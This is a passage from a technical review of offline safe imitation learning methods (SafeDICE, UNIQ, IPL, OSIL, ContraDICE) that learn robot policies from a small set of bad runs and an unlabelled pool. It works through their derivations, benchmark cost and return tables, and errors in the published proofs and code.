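SafeDICE came close to the good runs only on Walker, where it closed 87% of the gap between the cloned policy and those runs. On the other tasks it closed between 26% and 37%. The share of runs that broke the cost limit fell from 22% to zero on Walker, but only from 49% to 30% on Button. On Cartpole, the worst tenth of runs had a slightly higher cost with SafeDICE than with cloning (404 against 393). Jang and colleagues explain that a violation is unavoidable from some of the cart's starting positions.

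SafeDICE had lower costs on Walker, Goal and Button than COptiDICE, an offline reinforcement learning method. This was even though COptiDICE received the true reward and cost of every step, while SafeDICE had only a few labelled runs.

The pools in these tests probably had enough good runs to make subtraction fairly easy. A clone's average cost should roughly match its pool's, so the costs in the table suggest that between 44% and 70% of the runs were good. At those shares, subtraction multiplies errors in $d_B$ by at most about 1.3. The hardest mixture, in a separate test on Walker, had 250 good runs and 1,000 bad ones (20% good), and SafeDICE still outperformed the alternatives. In another test on Walker, its lead grew as the number of labelled bad runs fell from 50 to 5. These results are encouraging, but they don't cover pools with only 3% or 5% good data.

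### What is left after the subtraction

Hoang and colleagues, who proposed UNIQ as an alternative, object that the pool's quality is unknown, so SafeDICE may imitate undesirable behaviour. This objection fails if the two-part mixture equation holds, because the remainder is then exactly $d_G$, and a worse pool only means a smaller $\eta$ and larger errors.

But Hoang and colleagues describe a pool that may also contain random behaviour. Suppose a fraction $\mu$ comes from some other behaviour, $d_O$, that is neither good nor represented in the bad set. Even perfect subtraction then leaves

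$$\frac{\eta\, d_G + \mu\, d_O}{\eta + \mu}.$$

If 5% of the pool is good behaviour and 10% is this third kind, the third kind makes up two-thirds of what the policy imitates. So the objection is right for such pools, and it matters most when good data is scarce. For example, if a company's accident folder contains drivers who ran red lights but none who drove too close to the car ahead, SafeDICE removes the red-light running but leaves the tailgating. The policy would then tailgate more often than the drivers in the pool do.

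The bad set also has to contain each kind of bad behaviour in the right proportion. Suppose the bad runs in the pool are split equally between running red lights and following too closely, but 80% of the labelled bad runs are of red lights. SafeDICE's rule stops subtracting when no red-light runs are left in the pool, and three-quarters of the close-following runs still remain. If 5% of the pool is good, close following then makes up 88% of the target. Jang and colleagues tested a similar mismatch in a small grid world with two bad routes, and SafeDICE avoided both. The arithmetic suggests that it wouldn't always do so, especially when few runs are good.

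### Over the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks

In November 2026, Seo and colleagues published a much broader test on the 38 tasks of the DSRL safety benchmark, as part of their work on DexDICE. SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of them. The methods in this comparison had very different information:

| Method | Information used in training | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | Unsafe runs and high-return runs | 20 |
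| COptiDICE | True rewards and costs for the whole pool | 19 |
| CDT | True rewards and costs for the whole pool | 18 |
| FISOR | True rewards and costs for the whole pool | 4 |
| ICSDICE | True rewards for the pool, and safe runs | 22 |
| DexDICE | Safe runs, high-return runs and the pool | 7 |

Seo and colleagues attribute SafeDICE's failures to its bad set, which did not include enough of the unsafe behaviour and so left gaps for the policy to exploit. This is the same problem as the missing driving habit, on a larger scale.

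The listed inputs differ from the original design, in which SafeDICE subtracts the bad set from a general pool. If it subtracted from the high-return runs here, the relevant good share is the fraction of those runs that were safe. That fraction ranged from 3% to 52%, and sorting the tasks by it shows a clear pattern:

| Safe share of the high-return runs | Tasks | SafeDICE over the limit | COptiDICE over the limit |
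|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 12% to 25% | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| 30% or more | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Gaps in the bad set can't fully explain SafeDICE's failures. SafeDICE failed most often where safe runs were rarest, as error amplification predicts, but COptiDICE followed the same pattern without subtracting anything. COptiDICE also exceeded the limit on 17 of the 20 tasks SafeDICE failed, even though it had the true cost of every recorded step. On many of these tasks, high return and safety probably conflict so strongly that safe, high-return behaviour is hard to learn even with full labels.

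## Avoiding bad behaviour without any good examples

SafeDICE uses the bad set to infer good behaviour, then imitates it. UNIQ has the same data, a small bad set and a pool, but trains the policy to be as different from the bad set as possible. *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025) describes this as learning to avoid undesirable actions without expert data. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in December 2025, but the derivation and numbers below come from the first version, posted in October 2024.

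Avoiding a bad driver's behaviour specifies much less than matching it exactly, because a policy can differ from it in endlessly many ways. A car that never leaves the garage, for example, runs no red lights but is useless. UNIQ therefore also needs a training signal that keeps the policy useful, and most of that signal has to come from the pool.

### Reading the reward off a score

UNIQ builds on inverse Q-learning. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives each state-action pair a score $Q(s,a)$, which is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Usually the reward is known and the learner has to find $Q$. Inverse Q-learning starts from $Q$ and computes everything else from it:

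$$V_Q(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_Q(a\mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)},$$

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V_Q(s')].$$

Here $V_Q(s)$ is the value of a state, $\pi_Q$ is the policy and $r_Q$ is the reward implied by the scores. Suppose stopping at a red light scores 2 and driving through scores 0. The policy then stops with probability 0.88. If the state after stopping has value 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for stopping must be $2 - 0.99 \times 1 = 1.01$.

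The learner can therefore search for a single function instead of a reward and a policy. *IQ-Learn* used this to imitate experts. In its simplest form, which Hoang and colleagues recover as a special case of their later work with both good and bad sets, the objective is

$$\min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V_Q(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{d_G}[r_Q(s,a)].$$

The first term equals the average reward of the policy $\pi_Q$ plus its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. Minimising the objective therefore selects rewards that are high for the expert and low for the policy, while the policy is always chosen to earn high rewards. These two effects oppose each other until the policy behaves like the expert.

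### Reversing the goal

UNIQ minimises

$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{d_B}[r_Q(s,a)] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V_Q(s)] + \psi(r_Q).$$

The first two terms are those of IQ-Learn with their signs reversed and the bad set in place of the expert data. The last term, $\psi$, is a regulariser that discourages extreme rewards. Training now selects rewards that are low for the bad runs and high for whatever the policy does. The policy is also trained to get high rewards, so the reward and policy updates both push it away from the bad set.

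For a fixed policy, choosing the best reward turns the objective into a distance $D_\psi$ between the policy's occupancy distribution and the bad one. The whole problem is then equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\; D_\psi(d^\pi, d_B) + H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. (The 2024 statement of this result has a minus sign before the entropy, but the rest of the derivation requires a plus.)

Reversing the signs of the terms in IQ-Learn's objective, as UNIQ does, removes the guarantee that the objective is convex. $V_Q$ is convex in $Q$ and $r_Q$ is concave, so both terms of IQ-Learn's objective are convex and every local minimum is global. In UNIQ both terms are concave. The regulariser may add enough convexity to offset this, but that isn't guaranteed, so different training runs could converge to different solutions.

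The choice of $\psi$ therefore matters, but the stated implementation doesn't match the theory. The proofs require $\psi$ to be convex and non-increasing, while the implementation uses $\psi(t) = t - t^2$, which is concave and increases up to $t = 1/2$. Minimising it would favour ever more extreme values of $t$, the opposite of regularisation. Perhaps the formula came from an objective meant to be maximised and kept its sign. With the sign changed, $t^2 - t$ is convex and does limit the rewards, although it is non-increasing only up to $1/2$. For reproducing UNIQ, checking the released code is probably safer than relying on the formula.

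### Letting the pool stand in for the bad set

The bad set is small, and an offline learner needs many recorded transitions to learn $Q$. UNIQ therefore replaces the average over the bad set with a weighted average over the pool:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_B}[r_Q] = \mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\rho\, r_Q], \qquad \rho(s,a) = \frac{d_B(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}.$$

To estimate $\rho$, it trains two classifiers on the bad set and the pool, one to recognise examples from the bad set and the other to recognise examples from the pool. It then divides the first classifier's output by the second's. With perfect classifiers, this gives the same ratio as $c/(1-c)$ from a single classifier.

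Hoang and colleagues describe their use of unlabelled data as unbiased, which is correct for this average because, with exact ratios, the average has the same value whatever the pool contains. But exact ratios may still give little information about which actions are bad. The ratios below are for the three-action example with 5% good data.

| Action | Bad behaviour | Pool, 5% good | Ratio | Ratio if half the pool were good |
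|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, typical of good runs | 0.01 | 0.0395 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Second, common in both | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third, typical of bad runs | 0.60 | 0.5705 | 1.05 | 1.97 |

The first action stands out in both pools. The third is almost indistinguishable from the second when 95% of the pool is bad, although bad runs take it 60 times as often as good runs do. The mixture equation explains this. If $x = d_B/d_G$ is how much more common a pair is in bad behaviour than in good, then

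$$\rho = \frac{x}{\eta + (1-\eta)\,x}.$$

The ratio rises with $x$, so it ranks the actions correctly, as Seo and colleagues found for ratios of safe data to the pool. But it never exceeds $1/(1-\eta)$, which is 1.053 here, even for an action that only bad drivers take, compared with 1 for braking at a junction.

SafeDICE magnifies this small difference, along with any error in it. UNIQ uses the ratio as it is, so it is less sensitive to errors, but it penalizes ordinary driving found in bad runs almost as much as running a red light.

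### What stops the policy from running away

Suppose we measured the distance from the bad set with the KL divergence. In a task with one state, adding the entropy would leave

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,d_B) + H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log d_B(a).$$

The objective is largest when the policy always takes the action that is rarest in the bad set. In the example, that is the first action, which bad runs take 1% of the time. The policy would take it every time, while good drivers take it 60% of the time. If there were a fourth action that nobody in the recordings took, such as driving along the pavement, its probability under $d_B$ would be zero. Choosing it would make the objective infinite, so the policy would drive along the pavement.

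UNIQ's distance depends on $\psi$ and need not become infinite, but the incentive is similar. The last step of the method limits the damage. Instead of using $\pi_Q$ directly, UNIQ trains the final policy by weighted cloning of the pool, with weights $e^{Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)}$. The result is

$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_U(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)},$$

where $\pi_U$ is the plain clone. An action missing from the pool keeps a probability of zero, however high its score. Hoang and colleagues state that this step recovers $\pi_Q$ exactly, but that holds only if the pool contains all actions equally often.

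When the pool is mostly bad, the clone's original action probabilities are hard to outweigh. Suppose the first action in the three-action example scores 3 points above the other two, whose scores are equal because their ratios are nearly equal. Its weight is then 20 times each of theirs. The policy takes it 45% of the time, up from 4%, but still takes the third action 33% of the time.

Two tests support this account of the pool's role. When Hoang and colleagues took the policy straight from $Q$, its performance fluctuated much more during training than with weighted cloning. They also tried learning from the bad set alone, once with inverse Q-learning and once by making the bad actions less probable. Both methods gave inconsistent results and failed to learn a correct policy. Lowering the probability of recorded actions does not specify what a robot should do instead. Language models trained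 only on rejected answers have the same problem.

### Much lower costs, sometimes at a high price

The main experiments use Goal and Button, two tasks from the SafeDICE tests that run in the Safety Gym simulator. Each task is tried with a simple robot, Point, and one that is harder to control, Car, giving four combinations. As in the SafeDICE tests, each pool mixes runs from a safe policy and an unsafe one. The bad set consists of the unsafe policy's runs that broke the cost limit.

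Each task has three difficulty levels. The main text of the 2024 version lists 100, 400 and 1,600 safe runs for levels 1, 2 and 3, always with 1,600 unsafe ones, so the hardest level would have the most safe data. The appendix gives the opposite order, and the results agree with the appendix. On Point-Goal, the safe policy has an average cost of 22 and the unsafe one 58, so policies cloned from pools with 50%, 20% and 6% safe runs should have average costs of about 40, 51 and 56. The measured costs also rise from level 1 to level 3, at 43, 49 and 51. The other tasks show the same pattern.

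The table below shows the results with that order. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost. The last column is for cloning trained only on the safe policy's runs.

| Task and level | Cost limit | Safe runs in the pool | Cloning the pool | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Cloning safe runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal-1 | 25 | 50% | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
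| Point-Goal-2 | 25 | 20% | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
| Point-Goal-3 | 25 | 6% | 27.1 / 51.0 | 27.1 / 50.7 | 26.4 / 40.6 | 25.9 / 26.0 |
| Car-Goal-1 | 25 | 50% | 32.0 / 43.4 | 29.8 / 36.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Car-Goal-2 | 25 | 20% | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
| Car-Goal-3 | 25 | 6% | 35.2 / 56.2 | 35.1 / 55.5 | 34.3 / 53.1 | 26.2 / 23.6 |
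| Point-Button-1 | 25 | 50% | 25.9 / 92.9 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Point-Button-2 | 25 | 20% | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Point-Button-3 | 25 | 6% | 30.6 / 130.9 | 30.3 / 128.6 | 14.9 / 55.5 | 16.4 / 29.1 |
| Car-Button-1 | 50 | 50% | 14.1 / 132.3 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 | 4.4 / 56.7 |
| Car-Button-2 | 50 | 20% | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.4 / 56.7 |
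| Car-Button-3 | 50 | 6% | 24.8 / 223.7 | 24.7 / 232.5 | 14.0 / 144.0 | 4.4 / 56.7 |

UNIQ had the lowest average cost of the six methods tested on all 12 datasets. It met the cost limit on five of them, and no other method met it on any. SafeDICE hardly improved on plain cloning when safe runs made up 20% or less of the pool. Errors in subtraction grow fastest in that range, and most of the original SafeDICE tests fell outside it. Hoang and colleagues also ran UNIQ on data supplied by SafeDICE's developers, with 300 good runs and 1,200 bad ones in the pool, and again got lower costs.

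On Point-Button-2, UNIQ cut the cost from 118.7 to 19.1, but the return fell from 29.2 to 10.3. Hoang and colleagues explain that the policy has no high-return options left once it avoids the undesired actions. This is partly right, since the safe runs also earn much less there. But cloning only those runs gives a return of 16.4, so UNIQ earned about a third less than a safe policy could have. The problem is clearer on Point-Goal-1, where a policy can be safe with almost no loss of return. UNIQ's return there was a fifth lower than the safe clone's, while its cost was only 2.5 points lower. The policy seems to have avoided some of the behaviour that good and bad runs share, as expected from the ratios in the three-action example.

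When safe runs were rarest, at 6%, UNIQ had the opposite problem. It closed 74% of the gap in cost between cloning the pool and cloning the safe runs on Point-Button, 48% on Car-Button, 42% on Point-Goal and only 10% on Car-Goal. Hoang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the quality of the pool does not affect the outcome of training. The table contradicts this, and so does the method, because UNIQ averages $\psi$ over the pool and then clones the pool.

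The labels may explain why the Goal tasks were harder. On Car-Goal, the unsafe policy's runs have an average cost of 62, but those that broke the limit average 91. So roughly a third of the runs, or somewhat more, stayed within the limit, presumably because the hazards happened to be out of the way. The share is similar on Point-Goal, but less than a tenth on the Button tasks. On the Goal tasks, then, the bad set differs from the rest of the unsafe data largely by bad luck, which a classifier that looks at single actions can hardly detect.

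Low averages also hide some bad runs. On Point-Button-2, where UNIQ's average of 19.1 meets the limit of 25, the worst tenth of its runs averaged 81.1. On Point-Goal-1, its worst tenth averaged 101.0, more than the 90.1 of an adapted version of DWBC whose average cost was higher. (The 2024 version prints the same worst-tenth figures for UNIQ and three other methods on Point-Button-2 and Point-Button-3, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

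### One bad run can be enough

UNIQ did far better on two walking tasks with a speed limit, where the pools again held 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs. With a single labelled bad run, its results were:

| Robot | Method | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | SafeDICE | 2,910 | 576 |
| Cheetah | UNIQ | 2,755 | 0 |
| Cheetah | Average safe run | 2,751 | 14 |
| Ant | SafeDICE | 2,724 | 507 |
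| Ant | UNIQ | 2,841 | 17 |
| Ant | Average safe run | 2,830 | 19 |

Here UNIQ matched the safe runs in return and stayed within the limit. Using ten labelled bad runs instead of one cut DWBC's cost on Cheetah from 823 to 311, still far over the limit. The gains were much smaller for DWBC on Ant and for SafeDICE on both robots, and UNIQ's costs barely changed. A likely reason is that speeding shows in nearly every step, so even one bad run contains many examples of it. Speeding also puts the robot in states that safe runs rarely visit. In the Safety Gym tasks, a violation depends on where the hazards are, which changes with every run. Larger bad sets of up to 500 runs generally lowered costs there, and with enough bad runs UNIQ had a lower cost than the clone of the safe runs.

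### Comparing runs that are both bad

Preference learning is another way to use this data. It takes pairs of runs, one of them labelled better, and looks for rewards that explain the labels. The usual model says that run $\tau_1$ is better than run $\tau_2$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}},$$

where $R$ is the total of the learned rewards. Without any labelled good runs, the only comparison available is to call each run from the pool better than each run from the bad set. Hoang and colleagues tested this with a method called IPL, which reads the rewards off a Q-function as UNIQ does.

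IPL had a higher cost than plain cloning on 11 of the 12 Safety Gym datasets. Hoang and colleagues blame the pairs, most of which compare one undesired run with another. At 6% safe runs, about 16 pairs in 17 are of this kind. The label on such a pair is arbitrary, because both runs come from the same policy and one happens to be in the bad set.

 

Arbitrary labels should do less harm with unlimited data, because no reward that depends only on the kind of run can explain them. However, a neural network can lower its loss by memorising which unsafe runs are in the bad set, and training strongly favours this when 16 of every 17 pairs have arbitrary labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because IPL still had a higher cost than cloning (114.5 against 92.9) on Point-Button-1, where half the pool is safe.

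The same kind of label worked better in *OSIL*. It criticises preference learning for assuming that the runs in the pool are safe, yet trains its own cost model to give every bad run a higher cost than every run in the pool. It reports no loss of performance from this, probably because runs in the pool do have lower costs on average. However, *OSIL* uses the learned costs only to limit a policy that otherwise clones the pool, whereas IPL has to derive the whole policy from the comparisons.

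### What the pool has to supply

Knowing what is bad does not define what is good, so every method with this data needs the pool to contain good alternatives. *OSIL* makes the assumption explicit by requiring that all runs in the pool have a high return. It then proves that a policy close to the pool's cannot do much worse:

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}.$$

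Here $J$ is the expected return and $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any action's value differs from the average in its state. The guarantee is loose, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ even a divergence of 0.01 allows a loss of $20\epsilon$. But it explains why cloning the pool is a reasonable default when everyone in it is competent and only some are careless.

UNIQ implicitly relies on the same assumption. Suppose that 5% of a pool is good, 85% is bad and 10% comes from a broken controller that always takes a fourth action, which appears in neither good nor bad runs. The fourth action's ratio is zero, while the first action's is 0.26. UNIQ therefore penalises the broken controller less than it penalises good driving. The published experiments don't test this case, because every run in their pools comes from one of two trained policies.

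Even those pools did not always contain good alternatives. On Car-Button, the safe policy earned an average return of 4.1, compared with 25.5 for the unsafe one. A learner that avoided the bad set perfectly and copied the rest would therefore still press very few buttons.

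## Moving toward the good data and away from the bad at once

UNIQ relies on the pool to rule out the many useless ways of avoiding bad behaviour. Even one good run would narrow the choice a great deal. ContraDICE, which Hoang and colleagues published in May 2025, trains the policy to move toward the behaviour in a small good set and away from the behaviour in a small bad set, while the pool supplies most of the training records.

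The work went to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under a new name. Singapore Management University's *DualCOIL* (2026) announces a pre-conference talk on the work, with an abstract that describes the same objective and main theorem. The proofs and scores below come from the May 2025 version.

### One divergence minus another

ContraDICE looks for the occupancy distribution that solves

$$\min_d\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_B) \quad\text{subject to the flow constraint.}$$

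The repulsion weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the objective pushes away from the bad set, relative to its pull toward the good set. At $\alpha = 0$ the method only imitates the good set.

Subtracting one convex function from another usually gives something that isn't convex. DemoDICE's derivation would then fail. Here convexity survives, which we can see by writing out both divergences and collecting terms:

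$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;+\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\alpha\log d_B - \log d_G\big).$$

Both divergences contain $\sum d\log d$, so the subtraction leaves $1-\alpha$ of it. The second sum is linear in $d$. Since $d\log d$ is convex, the whole objective is convex for any $\alpha$ up to 1. (The printed proof has $d_B$ and $d_G$ where their logarithms belong, but the conclusion is right.)

The convexity condition limits the weight $\alpha$, not the number of bad runs. This weight multiplies a divergence between probability distributions, which sum to 1 however many runs they come from. The walking experiments used ten bad runs for every good one, with $\alpha$ at 0.4 or 0.6. The condition is easy to misread because the abstract says that the objective is convex when expert demonstrations "outweigh" undesirable ones.

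Most other divergences would not work. Many of them belong to a family, the f-divergences, that measures the distance from $q$ to $p$ as $\sum q\, f(p/q)$ for some convex function $f$. With such a divergence, the curvature of the objective at a single pair is

$$\frac{f''(d/d_G)}{d_G} - \alpha\,\frac{f''(d/d_B)}{d_B}.$$

For the KL divergence, $f''(u) = 1/u$ and the curvature is $(1-\alpha)/d$, which doesn't depend on either data distribution. Apart from rescaling, no other choice of $f$ has this property. For the $\chi^2$ divergence, the curvature is $2/d_G - 2\alpha/d_B$. In the three-action example with $\alpha = 0.5$, this is about −97 for the first action, so the objective is concave rather than convex at the action the policy should learn.

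Putting the data first in the KL divergence causes the opposite problem. The curvature is then $(d_G - \alpha d_B)/d^2$, which is negative for the third action. Up to a constant, this objective is the cloning loss on the good runs minus $\alpha$ times the cloning loss on the bad ones, which many people would try first. Its value falls without limit as the probability of the third action approaches zero.

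### What the ideal policy does

If we leave out the flow constraint, the best distribution for $\alpha$ below 1 is

$$d \;\propto\; \left(\frac{d_G}{d_B^{\,\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} = \; d_G\left(\frac{d_G}{d_B}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The pool doesn't appear. The second form, which is easier to read, starts from good behaviour and multiplies each pair's probability by a power of the ratio of its probability in good behaviour to its probability in bad. The power is 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$. In the three-action example, this gives the following policies.

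| Action | Good policy | Bad policy | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.809 | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.189 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Good runs rarely took the third action to begin with, so nearly all of the first action's gain comes from the second. The data give no reason to treat the second action as bad, since good and bad runs take it equally often. SafeDICE's exact subtraction would leave it at 0.39, but ContraDICE pushes it lower by exaggerating the differences between good and bad behaviour.

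This does no harm if one good action per state is enough, as for a walking robot that needs only one gait. It is harmful if the proportions matter, for instance because the recorded state leaves something out. Suppose the second action is braking for pedestrians whom the car's sensors didn't record. These pedestrians are present in 39% of the visits to this state, and all drivers brake for them. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the policy brakes in only 1% of the visits.

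The objective also changes how often the policy visits each kind of situation. Suppose good drivers spend 10% of their time waiting at red lights and 90% on the open road, while bad drivers spend 2% and 98%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the objective's optimum is 38% of the time at red lights, and a car could move toward this by choosing routes with more lights. The flow constraint rules out only the distributions that no policy could produce, so it wouldn't prevent such detours.

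Rare good actions can also cause problems. If we add a fourth action that good drivers take once in a thousand times and bad drivers once in a million, its probability under the policy is about 3% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 99% at $\alpha = 0.8$. Ten bad runs are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in ten thousand, so at high $\alpha$ an estimation error could determine what the policy does.

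On the other hand, the good set fixes the weakness that UNIQ and SafeDICE share. Both could copy a broken controller whose behaviour appears in neither labelled set. If the broken controller's action, or driving along the pavement, has an estimated probability of one in a million under both good and bad behaviour, ContraDICE's formula gives it at most one in a million for any $\alpha$ below 1.

### A repulsion weight of one or more

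At $\alpha = 1$ the term $\sum d\log d$ disappears, and the objective becomes

$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\log\frac{d_G(s,a)}{d_B(s,a)}\right].$$

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a made-up reward, and nothing in it keeps the policy near any data. In the three-action example, the policy always takes the first action. If the rare fourth action is available, the policy always takes that one instead, because its ratio of 1,000 is higher than the first action's 60.

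When $\alpha$ is above 1, the objective is concave, so its minimum lies at a corner of the space of possible distributions. With a single state, the corners are the policies that always take the same action, and each is a local minimum. Even the policy that always takes the third action is one, although the region from which optimization converges to it is extremely small when $\alpha$ is only slightly above 1. The formula for the weights also no longer applies.

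### Two classifiers and a score

To learn from recordings, ContraDICE has to bring the pool back in. Inserting $d_U$ into both logarithms turns the objective into

$$(1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U) - \mathbb{E}_d[\Psi(s,a)], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d_G}{d_U} - \alpha\log\frac{d_B}{d_U}.$$

The score $\Psi$ is high for pairs that are common in good behaviour and rare in bad. Sikchi and colleagues give the same rewriting for $\alpha = 0$. When there is a bad set, the coverage assumption also applies to the bad runs. Hoang and colleagues meet it by adding the good set to the pool, which already contains the bad runs. Seo and colleagues also include their labelled runs in the pool, which keeps the ratios finite.

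The ratios come from two discriminators, one trained to distinguish the good set from the pool and the other to distinguish the bad set from the pool.

Apart from the bad set's contribution to the score, this is DemoDICE's problem with $1+\lambda$ replaced by $1-\alpha$. The replacement reverses the effect on the weights. DemoDICE flattens the density ratios, which pulls the policy toward the pool, while ContraDICE sharpens them. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the ideal weight on a record, ignoring the flow constraint, is

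$$\delta(s,a) = e^{\Psi/(1-\alpha)} = \left(\frac{d_G}{d_U}\right)^{2.5}\left(\frac{d_B}{d_U}\right)^{-1.5}.$$

If the first classifier's ratio is 10 times too large, the weight is 316 times too large. The method is therefore more sensitive to an overconfident classifier than DemoDICE is.

### From the score to a policy

Like UNIQ, ContraDICE trains a Q-function and reads the implied reward $r_Q$ from it. The value of a state now depends on the pool's clone $\pi_U$ and on a temperature $\beta$:

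$$V_Q(s) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_U(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

With these definitions, the Lagrangian derivation leads to

$$\min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V_Q] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{\Psi - r_Q}{1-\alpha}\right)\right].$$

The exponential can become so large that training breaks down. Hoang and colleagues tried limiting its argument to between −7 and 7. That stopped the numerical failures, but it lowered the scores, and on some tasks the method no longer learned properly. They prefer to replace the part of the exponential that contains $r_Q$ with a straight line, using $e^t \ge 1+t$. Without a constant, the result is

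$$\min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V_Q] - \mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\delta\, r_Q].$$

This is convex in $Q$ and never exceeds the original objective. Hoang and colleagues present the lower bound as an advantage, but it helps little when minimising over $Q$, because a low bound doesn't imply a low value of the original.

A more serious problem is that raising all the scores together lowers the new objective without limit. Adding a constant $k$ to every score changes the objective by $(1-\gamma)\,k\,(1-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\delta])$. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the average of $\delta$ is greater than 1 unless good and bad behaviour are identical, so this change is negative when $k$ is positive. In the three-action example, the average is about 2 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 36 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The method needs the regulariser $\tfrac12 r_Q^2$, which Hoang and colleagues add to keep the rewards from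 diverging.

The regulariser also makes the algorithm simpler than its derivation suggests. In the pseudo-code, $V$ is a separate network that stays fixed while $Q$ changes, so the first term has no effect on $Q$. Writing $x = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for the reward on one record, what remains is

$$-\delta x + \tfrac12 x^2 = \tfrac12(x-\delta)^2 - \tfrac12\delta^2.$$

The update therefore fits $Q(s,a)$ to $\delta(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ by least squares, which is ordinary value learning with $\delta$ as the reward. As the pseudo-code is written, ContraDICE is offline reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the two classifiers. That reward can't be negative, so an action typical of bad runs gets a reward near zero, not a penalty.

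A full round of training has three steps:

1. Fit $Q(s,a)$ to $\delta(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$ on records from the pool.
2. Fit $V$ by minimising the average of $e^t - t - 1$, where $t = (Q-V)/\beta$. The minimum is the formula for $V_Q$ above, and this way the learner avoids a sum over all actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous.
3. Clone the pool with weights $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$.

The final policy is proportional to $\pi_U(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, so it depends on the pool even though the ideal solution doesn't. If the three-action example is treated as a single-step task with $\alpha = 0.2$, the rewards $\delta$ are about 42, 1 and 0.006. The ideal solution takes the first action 81% of the time and the third 0.2% of the time. At $\beta = 5$ the policy takes the first action 99% of the time, while at $\beta = 20$ it takes the first action only 25% of the time and the third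 44% of the time. In longer tasks the rewards add up over many steps, so a larger $\beta$ does less harm, but no theorem connects $\beta$ to the difference of divergences.

### Judging an action by the next state

In the theory, $\Psi$ scores state-action pairs. In the pseudo-code, both classifiers take only the next state $s'$ as input, so $\Psi$ measures whether an action led to a state typical of good runs. The problem is still convex, as it is for any fixed score, but its objective is no longer the difference between the two divergences.

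This probably makes little difference for a simulated robot, because its joint angles and speeds after a step reveal most of what it just did. The change matters when a good and a bad action lead to the same next state. In the ten-step task, wrong actions make the run fail without changing which states it visits, so ContraDICE learns the same policy as plain behavior cloning, as does the SMODICE method of Ma and colleagues.

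In driving, whether a state reveals that a car ran a red light depends on what the state records. When a car is in the middle of a junction and the light is still red, the violation is visible only if the state still includes the light after the car passes the stop line.

### Weighting by value or by advantage

Earlier methods usually weight each cloned action by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$, which depends on how much better the action is than the average in its state. ContraDICE leaves out $V$, and Hoang and colleagues prove that this gives the same best policy. The factor $e^{-V(s)/\beta}$ is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels when we normalize the action probabilities.

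The proof assumes that the learner can choose the probabilities in each state separately. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so improving its fit in one state can worsen it in another. Under advantage-weighting, a visit to any state has an average weight of 1. Under Q-weighting, the average weight is $e^{V(s)/\beta}$, so states with a high value count for more.

In an extreme case, a network can't distinguish two states that occur equally often. The best action is to accelerate in the first and brake in the second. If $V$ is $3\beta$ higher in the first, advantage-weighting trains the network to accelerate half the time, and Q-weighting trains it to accelerate 95% of the time.

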